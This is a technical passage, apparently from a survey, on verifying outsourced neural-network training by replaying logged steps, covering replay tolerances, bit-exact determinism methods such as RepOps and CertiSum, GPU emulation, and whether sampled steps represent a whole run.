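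A verifier can't use the theorem to choose δ, because the theorem concerns the number of paths and δ concerns the distance between them. Two paths that differ only in the last digit of one weight count as different, just like two that lead to unrelated models. Entropy can even be zero when the replay error is not. In the deterministic LeNet test, neither GPU had any randomness left, yet their results differed from each other by more than in ordinary mode.

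Accumulated noise also seems too small to explain the drift that Jia and colleagues measured. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each were at most 0.001 of the reference distance, the total for ResNet-20 after 78,000 steps would typically be at most 0.001 × √78,000, or about 0.28, but the measured error was 0.955. The one-step figure is too coarse to rule out accumulated noise, but a likely explanation is that training amplifies small differences, because once two sets of weights differ, their gradients differ too.

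The premise that the noise is independent and identically distributed is doubtful. Fang and colleagues call it oversimplified, and later measurements support them. When Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten GPUs, the differences in the gradients were typically larger early in the run than later, so the noise is not identically distributed. Independence is questionable too, because two GPU types that add numbers in different fixed orders use those same orders at every step. A single δ that is large enough for the early steps will be looser than necessary later.

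### The smallest and largest workable tolerance

Fang and colleagues also ask what the best tolerance would be if the verifier knew the noise exactly. Let g be the update (the change in the weights) that an honest machine computes from a given checkpoint. g varies slightly between executions, and ḡ is its average. The verifier accepts any update within a distance δ of ḡ.

The verifier wants to accept at least a share τ of honest updates, for example 99%. As δ grows from zero, the accepted share rises continuously from 0 towards 1. It must reach τ somewhere, so there is a smallest tolerance that is large enough:

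δ_min = the smallest δ for which P(‖g − ḡ‖ ≤ δ) ≥ τ

The verifier also wants to accept no more than a share λ of false updates, written ĝ. That share rises with δ as well, so there is a largest tolerance that stays within the limit:

δ_max = the largest δ for which P(‖ĝ − ḡ‖ ≤ δ) ≤ λ

Any tolerance from δ_min to δ_max meets both requirements. If δ_max is smaller than δ_min, none does.

Suppose that 99% of honest updates fall within 0.002 of the average, and only 1% of false ones fall within 0.005 of it. Any tolerance between 0.002 and 0.005 then accepts at least 99% of honest updates and at most 1% of false ones. If 1% of false updates fell within 0.001 instead, the verifier would have to reduce the noise, for instance by checking shorter segments, or else reject more honest updates or accept more false ones.

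The results prove that these limits exist but give no way to calculate them. Nobody has a precise model of the noise. The upper limit also assumes that false updates follow a known probability distribution, but a dishonest trainer can choose them, so a tolerance that works against one kind of cheating may fail against another.

The verifier doesn't know ḡ either. It compares the log with a single replay, and both contain noise. If the noise in each is independent and equally large, the average squared distance between them is twice the average squared distance of either one from ḡ. The tolerance then has to be about 1.4 times as large as it would be if the verifier could compare the log with ḡ directly. If the trainer and verifier use different GPU types, their averages may also differ, which adds to the distance.

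The share τ also applies to a single segment, and one failure is enough to reject the log, so Jia and colleagues write the chance that a log passes as a product over all the segments checked. With τ = 0.99 and independent errors, an honest trainer would pass a check of 1,000 segments about once in 23,000 attempts. For the trainer to pass 99% of the time, τ would have to be about 0.99999. The choice of δ therefore depends on the largest and rarest honest errors, which are also the hardest to measure.

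### A tolerance proportional to the update

Forged logs passed a fixed tolerance in the experiments of Fang and colleagues, even when the verifier replayed every segment. Their response was to let δ depend on how far the weights moved. Let g now be the logged update, Wₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ, and let g′ be the replayed one, W′ₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ. Both start from the same checkpoint, so ‖g − g′‖ is simply the replay error. The verifier accepts the segment if

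‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a fixed factor. If both updates are a tenth as long, the tolerance is a tenth as large.

The rule also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. Fang and colleagues argue that honest noise should affect direction least. An update in the opposite direction would raise the loss, and training succeeds on noisy machines, so noise probably doesn't turn updates very far. They prove that some value of α will enforce any chosen maximum angle between the updates.

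For α = 1, the angle between g and g′ is always less than 60 degrees. If g and g′ are drawn as arrows from the same point, joining their tips gives a triangle with sides ‖g‖, ‖g′‖ and ‖g − g′‖. The rule makes ‖g − g′‖ strictly shorter than the other two sides, so the angle opposite it, which is the angle between g and g′, is the smallest of the three. Since the three angles add up to 180 degrees, the smallest must be under 60. For smaller α, the same geometry gives a limit of 2 · arcsin(α/2), which is about 29 degrees for α = 0.5 and 6 degrees for α = 0.1.

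A factor of 1 is still lenient. It allows an angle of nearly 60 degrees between the replayed and logged updates, and the replayed update can be almost twice as long as the logged one, or only slightly more than half as long. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, it nevertheless rejected the forged logs that had passed the fixed tolerance. They also tested honest training with very small updates, where the tolerance is smallest, and a model trained with a learning rate 100 times lower passed in all five runs.

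Fang and colleagues stress that the rule is not provably optimal. They define the optimal tolerance as the smallest one at each step that still accepts the required share of honest updates. Finding it would require knowing the distribution of the noise, which depends on the trainer's hardware and software. The right limit on the angle also depends on the hardware and software. A factor of 1 works in these tests, but there is no proof that it is the best choice. Fang and colleagues also leave open whether an adversary could get past even an optimal tolerance.

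Some errors do not shrink when the update does. For example, Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving checkpoints in a 16-bit format, which can change each weight by up to about 0.05%. The weび vector of ResNet-20 has a Euclidean length of about 55, so rounding can shift a saved checkpoint by up to 0.027. If a segment moves the weights less than that, an honest log may fail the proportional test. A verifier who uses this test should therefore ask for checkpoints in full precision.

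### Tolerances measured on many machines

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets tolerances for inference by measuring the numerical noise in honest runs on several GPU types. It checks each operation of a network separately, such as one matrix product, and compares two ways of setting the tolerance for that operation.

The theoretical way starts from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. When a computer adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ one after another, the rounding error is at most about

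(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. For 4,096 numbers, the bound is 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. This is the worst case, in which all the roundings err in the same direction. If they partly cancel, a bound of roughly 4 · u · √n holds at least 99.93% of the time, and for 4,096 numbers it is 16 times smaller.

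A verifier can set the tolerance empirically by running the same inputs on different GPUs and measuring how much the results differ. Yao and colleagues used four GPU types and 50 inputs per model. For each operation and pair of GPUs, they computed the 1st to 100th percentiles of the differences between corresponding output values. They then took the largest value found at each percentile and tripled it as a safety margin. In language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. None of 1,000 honest executions exceeded the empirical tolerances, and no deliberate manipulation in their tests changed a model's answer while staying within them. A few manipulations of Qwen3-8B succeeded within the theoretical bounds, even the tighter ones that allow for errors cancelling out.

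Theoretical error bounds hold for any hardware that follows the arithmetic standard, but they become far too loose when carried through a deep network, so Yao and colleagues apply them to one operation at a time. A verifier that checks only a training segment's final weights cannot do this, because the errors of many operations have already combined.

In 2026, Su and colleagues extended the empirical method to training. Their verifier compares gradients rather than weights, because some optimizer settings can hide a deviation by limiting or rescaling the gradient before it changes the weights. It also uses percentiles instead of a single distance. For example, if a model has a million weights and honest noise changes each gradient entry by 10⁻⁶, the Euclidean distance is 10⁻³. Changing only one entry by 10⁻³ gives the same distance, but the largest single difference is a thousand times greater.

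They set the limits from a short run before the trainer starts, with separate limits for each segment length. Honest differences are typically largest early in training, so limits from the early steps also cover the later ones, though more loosely than necessary. With unchanged training settings, the check wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. When they reused the limits for other datasets, input lengths, trained layers or verifier GPUs, the rate averaged 0.055% and was at most 1.1%. Nguyen and colleagues combine measurement with the proportional rule by calibrating δ on the verifier's own replays and scaling the error by how far the segment moved.

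Measured tolerances depend on the machines and settings used for calibration, so new hardware or software may require new measurements. The verifier also accepts deviations smaller than the noise, which Su and colleagues say they do not aim to detect. They tested whether an adversary who knew the tolerances could use such deviations to change chosen predictions, and the attack failed in every setting they tried. This is encouraging, but a better attack might succeed.

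## Making repeated steps match exactly

If an honest replay always produced exactly the same bits as the original step, the verifier could set the tolerance δ to zero and, as in Berghoff's design, check only that its result has the same hash as the trainer's.

With exact matching, the trainer only has to send the checkpoint at the start of a segment, because the verifier can check the one at the end against its hash. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for 80,000 steps fit in 2.6 megabytes. The verifier also doesn't have to measure noise beforehand, and a dishonest trainer can't hide small deviations in it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, requires exact equality because a trainer could otherwise stay within a tolerance at every step and still shift the model over many steps.

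Arun and colleagues took about 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash the weights and optimizer state of a language model with one billion weights, and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. With a tolerance of zero, an honest segment fails if a hardware fault changes even one bit of one weight.

### The same hardware and software

The simplest way to get identical bits is to give the verifier the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. This removes differences in circuits, kernels, compilers and library versions without slowing the trainer down.

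Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how well this works for inference. With the GPU type, software versions, number format, number of GPUs and batch size all fixed, repeated runs of standard software agreed bit for bit, even without deterministic settings. It made no difference which individual chips were used. Two versions of NVIDIA's A100 gave identical results, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A100 and the A40 did not match, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so matching the GPU generation is not enough. On the A100, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed nothing, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

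Cankaya found true randomness only in atomic additions, in a few kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. Training is harder to reproduce because atomic additions are common in the backward pass, so a verifier of training needs both matching hardware and deterministic settings. *ReplayAudit* reports bit-exact replays of fine-tuning under these conditions, after restoring the state of the random-number generator, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule.

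The verifier has to obtain the trainer's type of GPU and keep old software running. If the trainer splits sums across GPUs, the verifier needs the same arrangement of GPUs too. Rounding depends on the GPU type and the kernels, and often on the batch size, so a match can confirm the arithmetic and also give evidence that the trainer reported these correctly. Cankaya suggests that rules could require kernels whose results depend on whatever property an inspector wants to check. Methods that give the same bits on every machine don't provide this evidence.

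### Fixing the order of addition

Deterministic library settings replace atomic additions with additions in a fixed order. They remove the variation between runs on one machine, but results can still change with the GPU type, the library version and the number of GPUs.

How much determinism slows training depends on the kernels. Qiang and colleagues report that deterministic mode lowers throughput by up to 37.9%, and their better scheduling makes the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times faster. In a survey of methods, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of only 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models. According to Qiang and colleagues, industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice.

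Batch-invariant kernels also keep the order the same when the batch size changes. Fixing the order reduces the speed of matrix products by about 20%, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The slowdown is larger for a complete inference server, where LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34.35%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported.

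Batch-invariant kernels let a verifier with little memory run the forward pass in smaller batches and get the same results, but they don't guarantee that the gradient will match exactly. The gradient is a sum over all the examples, and its last digits depend on how the verifier groups them.

The number of GPUs needs its own remedy. Zhang and colleagues arrange the additions as a fixed tree. For eight products a to h, the tree is

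((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

With two GPUs, each computes one half. With four, each computes one pair, and the software then combines the pairs in the tree's order. Either way, the machines perform the same seven additions and get the same bits. Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead as 22–63%. With the tree, the result no longer depends on the number of GPUs in tensor parallelism, but different GPU types can still round differently inside their matrix circuits.

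### Logging the direction of rounding

Srivastava and colleagues get identical results from different GPU types without forcing them to add in the same order. Two machines that add in different orders usually get results that differ only in the last digits. The trainer therefore computes each layer in FP64, which keeps about sixteen decimal digits, and rounds the output to FP32 before passing it on. The rounding discards the digits where the machines differ, so both usually get the same FP32 number.

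Rounding to FP32 fails to make the trainer's and verifier's results match when a number falls close to the midpoint between two FP32 values. For simplicity, suppose both round to two decimals. The trainer gets 1.23499998, which rounds to 1.23, and the verifier gets 1.23500001, which rounds to 1.24. A difference of 0.00000003 has become 0.01 and will spread through the rest of the step. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down. The verifier, which had rounded up, then moves to the next lower value, 1.23.

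The verifier should not always follow the trainer's rounding direction. Suppose the trainer gets 1.23000001 and the verifier gets 1.22999998. Both round to 1.23, but the trainer rounded down and the verifier rounded up. If the verifier followed a logged "down", it would move to 1.22 and introduce an error. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its number is further than a threshold τ from the rounded value. With τ = 0.004, a number 0.00499998 from its rounded value gets a direction, while 1.23000001, which is 0.00000001 away, gets the entry "ignore".

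For each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, the procedure is as follows.

1. The trainer computes the layer's output in FP64.
2. For every number in the output, it logs "up", "down" or "ignore".
3. It rounds the numbers to FP32 and passes them to the next layer.
4. In the replay, the verifier computes the same layer in FP64 and rounds each number to the nearest FP32 value. Where the log has the opposite direction, it moves to the neighbouring value instead.

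The threshold has to be larger than the biggest difference between the two machines, and at least that much smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values. Srivastava and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each type of layer by comparing GPUs. For convolutions, which add up many products, they chose 0.305 of the gap. For normalization layers they could go up to 0.499, just below the midpoint, because the GPUs differed so little.

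They tested the method on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer's and verifier's models were identical for every pairing, but diverged when they rounded without using the log. A shared seed was not enough to make dropout match, because PyTorch's random numbers matched across GPU types only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers, so they had to generate longer sequences in blocks.

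| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the verifier had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

Packing works because each entry has only three possible values. Five entries have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into one byte.

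The times in the first row are very long for such small networks, so they probably already include the FP64 arithmetic, which these GPUs perform far more slowly than FP32. If so, the slowdown compared with ordinary training is much larger than the table shows. The logs also take up a lot of storage. Training ResNet-50 for 100 epochs takes about 78,000 steps, and at 96 megabytes per step the logs come to roughly 7.5 terabytes. The trainer has to keep all of them because it does not know which steps the verifier will choose, although only one entry in several million changes anything. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits instead of 32, the verifier had nothing to correct. But coarser rounding makes numbers near a midpoint less likely without ruling them out, so a guarantee still requires the log.

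The method removes differences between GPU types as long as they stay within the discarded digits, but Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees they will. The method also leaves a dishonest trainer a little freedom over the rounding, though Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little to plant a chosen backdoor. In their experiments, the trainer and the verifier each used a single GPU, and they leave distributed training, which large models need, to future work.

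### One order of operations on every device

Gensyn, a company that wants to pool computing power from many untrusted owners, takes a more direct approach. Its library RepOps makes every device perform the same floating-point operations in the same order. Arun and colleagues, who developed RepOps at Gensyn, illustrate this with matrix multiplication. The entries of the result do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them in parallel in any order. Within each entry, however, RepOps always adds the products one at a time, from first to last.

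This leaves some of the GPU's processors idle, especially for small matrices. In Gensyn's own measurements, multiplying 256 × 256 matrices took about three times as long as with NVIDIA's library. For large matrices, different parts of the paper give overheads ranging from under 30% to 70%. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. That version worked only in FP32 and on a single GPU.

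Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe how Gensyn extended the library to ordinary processors, Apple's GPUs and training on many GPUs. A fixed order of addition was not enough, because devices differ in other ways:

- Compilers decide differently when to fuse a multiplication with an addition, so RepOps always keeps the two separate.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. RepOps does the same on all other devices.
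- Random-number generators differ between devices even with the same seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

For training on a cluster, the library also fixes the order in which GPUs add their gradients together, and the data arrives in the same order however many GPUs there are. A verifier with a single device can then process each GPU's share of the batch in turn and add the gradients in the cluster's order. Together these measures stop differences in hardware, compilers and the number of GPUs from changing the results. Results may still differ between versions of RepOps. Gensyn warns in the documentation for its inference product that some records made with earlier versions may not reproduce with version 0.8.0.

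Making steps match exactly slows training considerably. Gensyn compared its training software with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model on 48 H100 GPUs. PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast, or 6.7 times as fast when Gensyn's software also hashed the full state at every step, as it did in the actual run. Gensyn narrowed the gap by doing most matrix products with 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result and the GPU can use its fast matrix circuits. On a single machine with eight GPUs, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast as the integer version and 12.2 times as fast as RepOps in BF16.

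Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, describe a similar library from Microsoft Research, which enforces correct rounding and a fixed order across platforms.

### Sums that are exact in any order

If a sum involves no rounding, the order of the additions does not affect the result. Rhyner and colleagues use this for training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent GPUs support. Each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale, and each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times that scale.

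All these values are whole multiples of half the scale, from 0 to 12. If every block has the same scale, each product is a whole number of units, at most 12 × 12 = 144. Adding 4,096 products gives at most 589,824 units. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, so no addition needs rounding. Any GPU that handles such numbers correctly will therefore get the same total in any order.

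The scales usually differ between blocks, and a wide spread can push the total above the limit. CertiSum therefore calculates an upper bound for each result, which takes little compute. If the bound is below 2²⁴ and the scales are within a safe range, it keeps the GPU's fast result. Otherwise it recomputes the sum exactly. In a test on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix-product results were small enough to be exact in any order of addition. For attention and most weight gradients, where results rarely pass this check, CertiSum skips it and uses the slower exact method.

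Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and the training states matched bit for bit between the two. On the AMD GPUs, they also matched when the training was split among GPUs in different ways. For larger inputs, a training step took 11.8–60.5% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training, but was still faster than in BF16 training. With exact sums, the result does not depend on the order of addition, the number of GPUs or their maker, but the method requires a number format with very few digits, so a trainer who prefers BF16 cannot use it.

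### Imitating one GPU on another device

Emulation puts all the extra work on the verifier. The trainer uses its normal fast kernels and records which GPU and software it used. The verifier then runs a program on a different machine that reproduces the way that GPU rounds every result.

This requires precise knowledge of the hardware. Badash and colleagues used the rules they had worked out for NVIDIA's matrix circuits to build Hawkeye, an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple laptop chip, while an A100 can do it in under a millisecond. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) built similar models and refined them until they matched the real circuits on ten million random inputs.

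Cankaya used this kind of knowledge to emulate a complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B. Besides modelling the matrix circuits, the emulator needed tables of the GPU's approximate exponentials and square roots, and a catalogue of the kernels that NVIDIA's library selects for each matrix shape. In the blocks tested, its results matched those of four GPU types bit for bit, except for one matrix product with short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's library used a kernel with an unpublished design.

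Emulation removes the need for matching hardware, but every new GPU design or kernel requires more reverse engineering. Emulation also cannot reproduce atomic additions, because nobody records the order in which they happen. Neither Hawkeye nor Cankaya's emulator has yet reproduced a full training step. Emulation is also slow, which matters less when the verifier checks only a small sample, but even one training step of a large model contains thousands of large matrix products.

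### The largest runs so far

Gensyn's OPEN-1B, from September 2026, appears to be the largest complete training run designed for exact replay on other hardware. Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over 27.8 days, using 48 H100 GPUs. The company published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

The evidence that replays match is weaker than the release suggests. Gensyn restarted the run several times from earlier checkpoints and used the hashes of the repeated steps to check each restart, but it did so on its own cluster. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. Anyone with the published tools can now try such a replay. At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 25 hours for the 100 steps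 between two checkpoints.

CertiSum has been shown on a larger model and on GPUs from two makers, but only for 200 steps. Leading developers have gone much further with determinism on their own machines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a frontier model, describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for all of training, with what the company calls minimal overhead. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the University of Michigan and ByteDance that uses bitwise comparison to find bugs in production training. These developers want exact repetition for debugging and stability, so they have little reason to make it work on an outsider's hardware. A verifier of a frontier run would probably still need the same type of GPU as the trainer.

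Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each replay a few steps of OPEN-1B until they have covered the whole run, which would take roughly as much computing as the training itself. If a verifier replays only 100 of the 80,957 steps and every hash matches, the verifier knows that the trainer computed those 100 as logged. For the other 80,857, the hashes show only that the trainer committed to some set of weights after each step. The 100 replayed steps would still match if some of the others were false, because each replay starts from whatever checkpoint the log contains.

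## What it means for some steps to represent the whole run

A verifier who replays 100 steps of OPEN-1B and finds that they all match still needs a reason to trust the other steps. The assumption of representativeness is meant to provide that reason. Fang and colleagues formulated the assumption because they saw that Jia and colleagues had relied on it without stating it.

### The definition and the lemma

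Let gᵢ be the update that the log records for step i, and gᵢ′ the update that the verifier gets by replaying it. Step i is invalid if ‖gᵢ − gᵢ′‖ > δᵢ, where δᵢ is the tolerance for that step. Fang and colleagues call a subset S of the steps representative if it meets this condition:

If any step i of the run is invalid, then at least one step j in S is invalid.

Steps i and j may be the same. The definition works in the same way for segments, with one update per segment.

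If a run contains invalid segments, a subset of its segments is representative exactly when it includes at least one of them. Suppose a log has 1,000 segments, and only 617 and 618 are invalid. The sets {617} and {3, 618} are both representative, but the first 600 segments together are not, because they include neither invalid segment. If every segment in a run is valid, any subset is representative, because there is no invalid segment to include.

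Fang and colleagues then prove a lemma: checking a representative subset is equivalent to checking every step. The proof has two parts.

- Suppose every step in S passes. If the run contained an invalid step, S would contain one too, and that step would have failed. So the run contains no invalid step, and a full check would also accept it.
- Suppose some step in S fails. That step is part of the run, so a full check would also find it and reject the log.

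The two checks lead to the same decision on whether to accept the log, but the smaller one does not show how many steps are invalid or where they are. Fang and colleagues also require that choosing S and replaying it take less work than replaying everything. Otherwise, the verifier could take S to be the whole run, which is always representative of itself.

### Why it is not enough that such a subset exists

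In its formal version, the assumption states that a run of T steps has a representative subset with fewer than T steps. For any run of two or more steps, this follows from the definition alone:

- If some step is invalid, let S contain only that step. S then contains an invalid step, so it is representative, and its size is 1, which is less than T.
- If no step is invalid, let S be the empty set. It is representative because there is no invalid step to account for, and its size is 0.

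The only exception is a run with a single, invalid step, where S has to be the whole run.

The assumption as written is therefore true of every realistic log, even one in which the trainer made up every step. It doesn't help the verifier, because S is chosen in the proof by looking at which steps are invalid, which is what the verifier is trying to find out. The verifier needs a rule for picking a representative subset from any log a trainer might submit, without replaying every step. This requirement is much stronger, and it is what Fang and colleagues have in mind when they list the choice of the subset as an open question.

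No fixed rule for choosing segments can meet this requirement in general unless the verifier checks all N of them. This holds even if the rule uses the results so far to choose the next segment. Suppose the verifier accepts an honest log after checking n segments, with n smaller than N. If one of the unchecked segments were invalid and the rest stayed the same, the verifier would check the same n segments, get the same results, and accept a log that it should reject. Choosing segments at random makes it impossible to predict which ones will go unchecked, but gives the verifier only a probability of finding the invalid one.

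The argument assumes that valid and invalid segments can occur in any combination and that the log contains no evidence of which segments are invalid. Representativeness can help a verifier only if at least one of these assumptions is false for real training.

### An error does not make the next replay fail

A false step usually changes all the later weights, since each set of weights is computed from the one before. The later steps can still be valid, however, because the verifier starts each replay from the weights in the log. Replaying only the last segment is therefore not enough to detect a false step earlier in the run.

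For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, its loss is (w − 10)²/2 and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient is w − 10, so each step moves w halfway towards 10. Starting from 0, honest training gives 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. Suppose the trainer's log contains 0, 5, 2, 6 and 8 instead.

| Step | Starting weight in the log | Result of the replay | Result in the log | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
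| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Only step 2 is invalid. Steps 3 and 4 are correct calculations from a wrong starting point, so a verifier who replays steps 1, 3 and 4 gets three exact matches. The final weight is 8, while honest training would have produced 9.375.

*ReplayAudit* likewise observes that, in language models, a corrupted state can affect all the later numbers while each later step remains correct. An invalid step does cause other checks to fail, but only until the next checkpoint. Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint every five steps and step 7 is false. To check any of steps 7 to 10, the verifier has to start from the checkpoint after step 5 and replay step 7, so all four checks fail. To check step 11, it starts from the checkpoint after step 10, and the replay matches. *ReplayAudit* therefore counts the steps at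 which a given verifier would reject the log, which can be more than the number of steps the trainer falsified.

Partial re-running has to check each sampled step independently, because it relies on being able to start from any logged checkpoint. If the verifier instead carried its own weights forward from the start of training, a false step would make them differ from the logged weights at every later checkpoint, but the verifier would have to repeat the whole run.

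Jia and colleagues' formula for the probability that a log passes has no term for the unreplayed segments.

### Continuity between segments

Each segment of a log must also begin with the weights the previous segment ended with. Otherwise, both segments can be valid on their own without belonging to the same run. The verifier can check this for every segment, including those it never replays, because it only has to compare hashes.

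In Su and colleagues' protocol, the trainer commits to one ordered list of states, and each segment runs from one entry to the next. Because the end of one segment and the start of the next are the same entry, the trainer cannot supply two different versions of that state. The verifier also checks that the list begins with the agreed starting model and ends with the delivered model. If the trainer was supposed to adjust only some of the weights, the verifier checks that the others have not changed.

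Nguyen and colleagues do not yet make this comparison in their protocol, which records the start and end of each segment separately. They acknowledge that a trainer could therefore submit segments from one run with a model from another. Ruling this out would take very little storage, since a log with 780 segments has 781 boundary states, and their hashes take up about 25 kilobytes in total.

The comparison should cover the optimizer state as well as the weights. Nguyen and colleagues save the optimizer state at the start of each segment but only the weights at its end. Even if each segment's final weights matched the next segment's starting weights, the comparison would not show that the optimizer's running averages at the start of a segment came from the steps before it. Su and colleagues include the optimizer state in their list but treat attacks aimed directly at it as out of scope.

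Hashes work here even when replays do not match exactly. The verifier compares two logged states, so rounding on its own machine does not affect the comparison, and the verifier can require the states to be identical.

A continuous log can still be false. In the false log of the one-weight model, 0, 5, 2, 6, 8, each step starts at the number where the previous one ended. Hashes can confirm that the trainer submitted an unbroken sequence of states, but the verifier has to replay a step to check that training leads from one state to the next.

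### What would make one step evidence of another

Fang and colleagues describe two kinds of update that could represent others. The first kind is updates that were necessary for the run to reach its final weights. The second is updates that could exist only if the earlier ones were correct. If a verifier could identify either kind, it could check those updates and draw conclusions about the rest.

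It is hard to show that a particular update was necessary. The loss of a deep network usually has many minima, and many valid sequences of updates can lead to each one. Different batches can even produce the same update. Even in the one-weight example, where the loss has only one minimum, no individual step is indispensable, because training approaches 10 from any starting point.

A correct update also tells the verifier little about the updates before it. The training software can compute a gradient for any weights of the right shape, including random numbers or weights edited by hand. Step 3 of the example would be just as valid if it started from 7.5 or from −1,000, as long as the log recorded the right result for that starting value. To treat a valid step as evidence about earlier ones, the verifier would need a way to recognize weights that only honest training on the stated data could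 have produced.

A statistical test can distinguish fresh random weights from trained ones, which provides a limited check on the beginning of a run. No comparable test exists for checking, partway through a run, whether every earlier step was correct. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust check will require a better understanding of how optimizers behave in deep networks, a long-standing research problem. They also conclude that a good rule for selecting steps must consider several updates together and how they relate to each other.

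Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly wrote in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that nobody had found a more efficient way to verify the integrity of training than to train again. Cryptographers can rewrite a computation so that a single error shows up throughout a proof, but ordinary training logs lack this property. The position had not changed in November 2026, when *ReplayAudit* limited the meaning of a successful audit to the segments the verifier had checked.

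### Choosing the largest updates

Jia and colleagues hoped to identify suspicious steps from the log, so their verifier replays the Q largest updates of each epoch.

Jia and colleagues give several reasons for checking the largest updates. Honest updates tend to be small, since a large step can overshoot the minimum. A trainer trying to save work would probably have to move the weights further per step, either by using a high learning rate for a short time or by jumping to weights it already had. They also expected errors in a false log to be easiest to detect in its largest updates. Finally, the verifier can rank updates by size without any training, although it has to read every checkpoint to do so, while a verifier who chooses segments at random needs only the checkpoints for those segments.

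A test of the rule used logs that joined parts of two unrelated runs. Each log consisted of thousands of valid steps and one false step, the jump from one run to the other. This jump was about as long as the distance between two independently trained models, and far longer than any valid step. Replaying only the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it.

For a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, the rule requires replaying 200 of the 78,000 steps. A random sample of that size would include the jump with a probability of 1/390. In this test, the rule always selected the jump, which was the only invalid step, so its subset was representative under the definition.

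The result depends on the false step being unusually large. In the one-weight example, the four logged moves have lengths 5, 3, 4 and 2. A verifier who replays the two largest checks steps 1 and 3, finds both valid, and accepts the log, even though step 2 is invalid. The rule selects updates by their individual lengths, and checking that the long ones are valid does not show that the shorter ones are. Fang and colleagues therefore argue that the rule does not satisfy representativeness. In their experiments, it failed every time the trainer could influence which steps the verifier would select.

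Jia and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness in 2021, and they suggested three remedies:

- **Use a larger Q.** This leaves fewer places for an invalid step to hide, but the cost rises in proportion. With 390 one-step segments per epoch, Q = 39 means repeating 10% of the training. As long as Q is below 390, some steps remain unchecked.
- **Replay some randomly chosen updates as well.** If the trainer commits to the log before the draw, it cannot influence which updates these are. The verifier then has some chance of finding an invalid step of any size.
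- **Test the model's performance from time to time during the run.** Jia and colleagues expected this kind of manipulation to make the model noticeably worse. The test is cheap, but it would miss false steps that leave performance unchanged.

The random checks are the most useful of these because they do not depend on what an invalid step looks like. They also make the verifier's conclusion probabilistic, because a random draw has only some chance of including an invalid step, whereas the largest-updates rule was supposed to select it whenever there was one.

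### Other clues in the log

To choose which steps to check, *ReplayAudit* uses both update size and the change in loss from one step to the next. For each quantity, the verifier calculates how far a step lies from the run's median, relative to the usual spread. It adds the two scores and ranks the steps by the total. It then draws most of the steps to check at random from the top 15%, and the rest from the remainder of the log.

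The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights in six runs of 200 steps each, and falsified five steps per run. In three runs they multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps, and in the other three they skipped the updates. The top 15% of the ranking, or 30 steps, contained three of the five falsified steps in each run with altered learning rates. In the runs with skipped updates, it contained one falsified step in one run and none in the other two. Those 30 steps were therefore representative in all three runs with altered learning rates, but in only one of the three with skipped updates.

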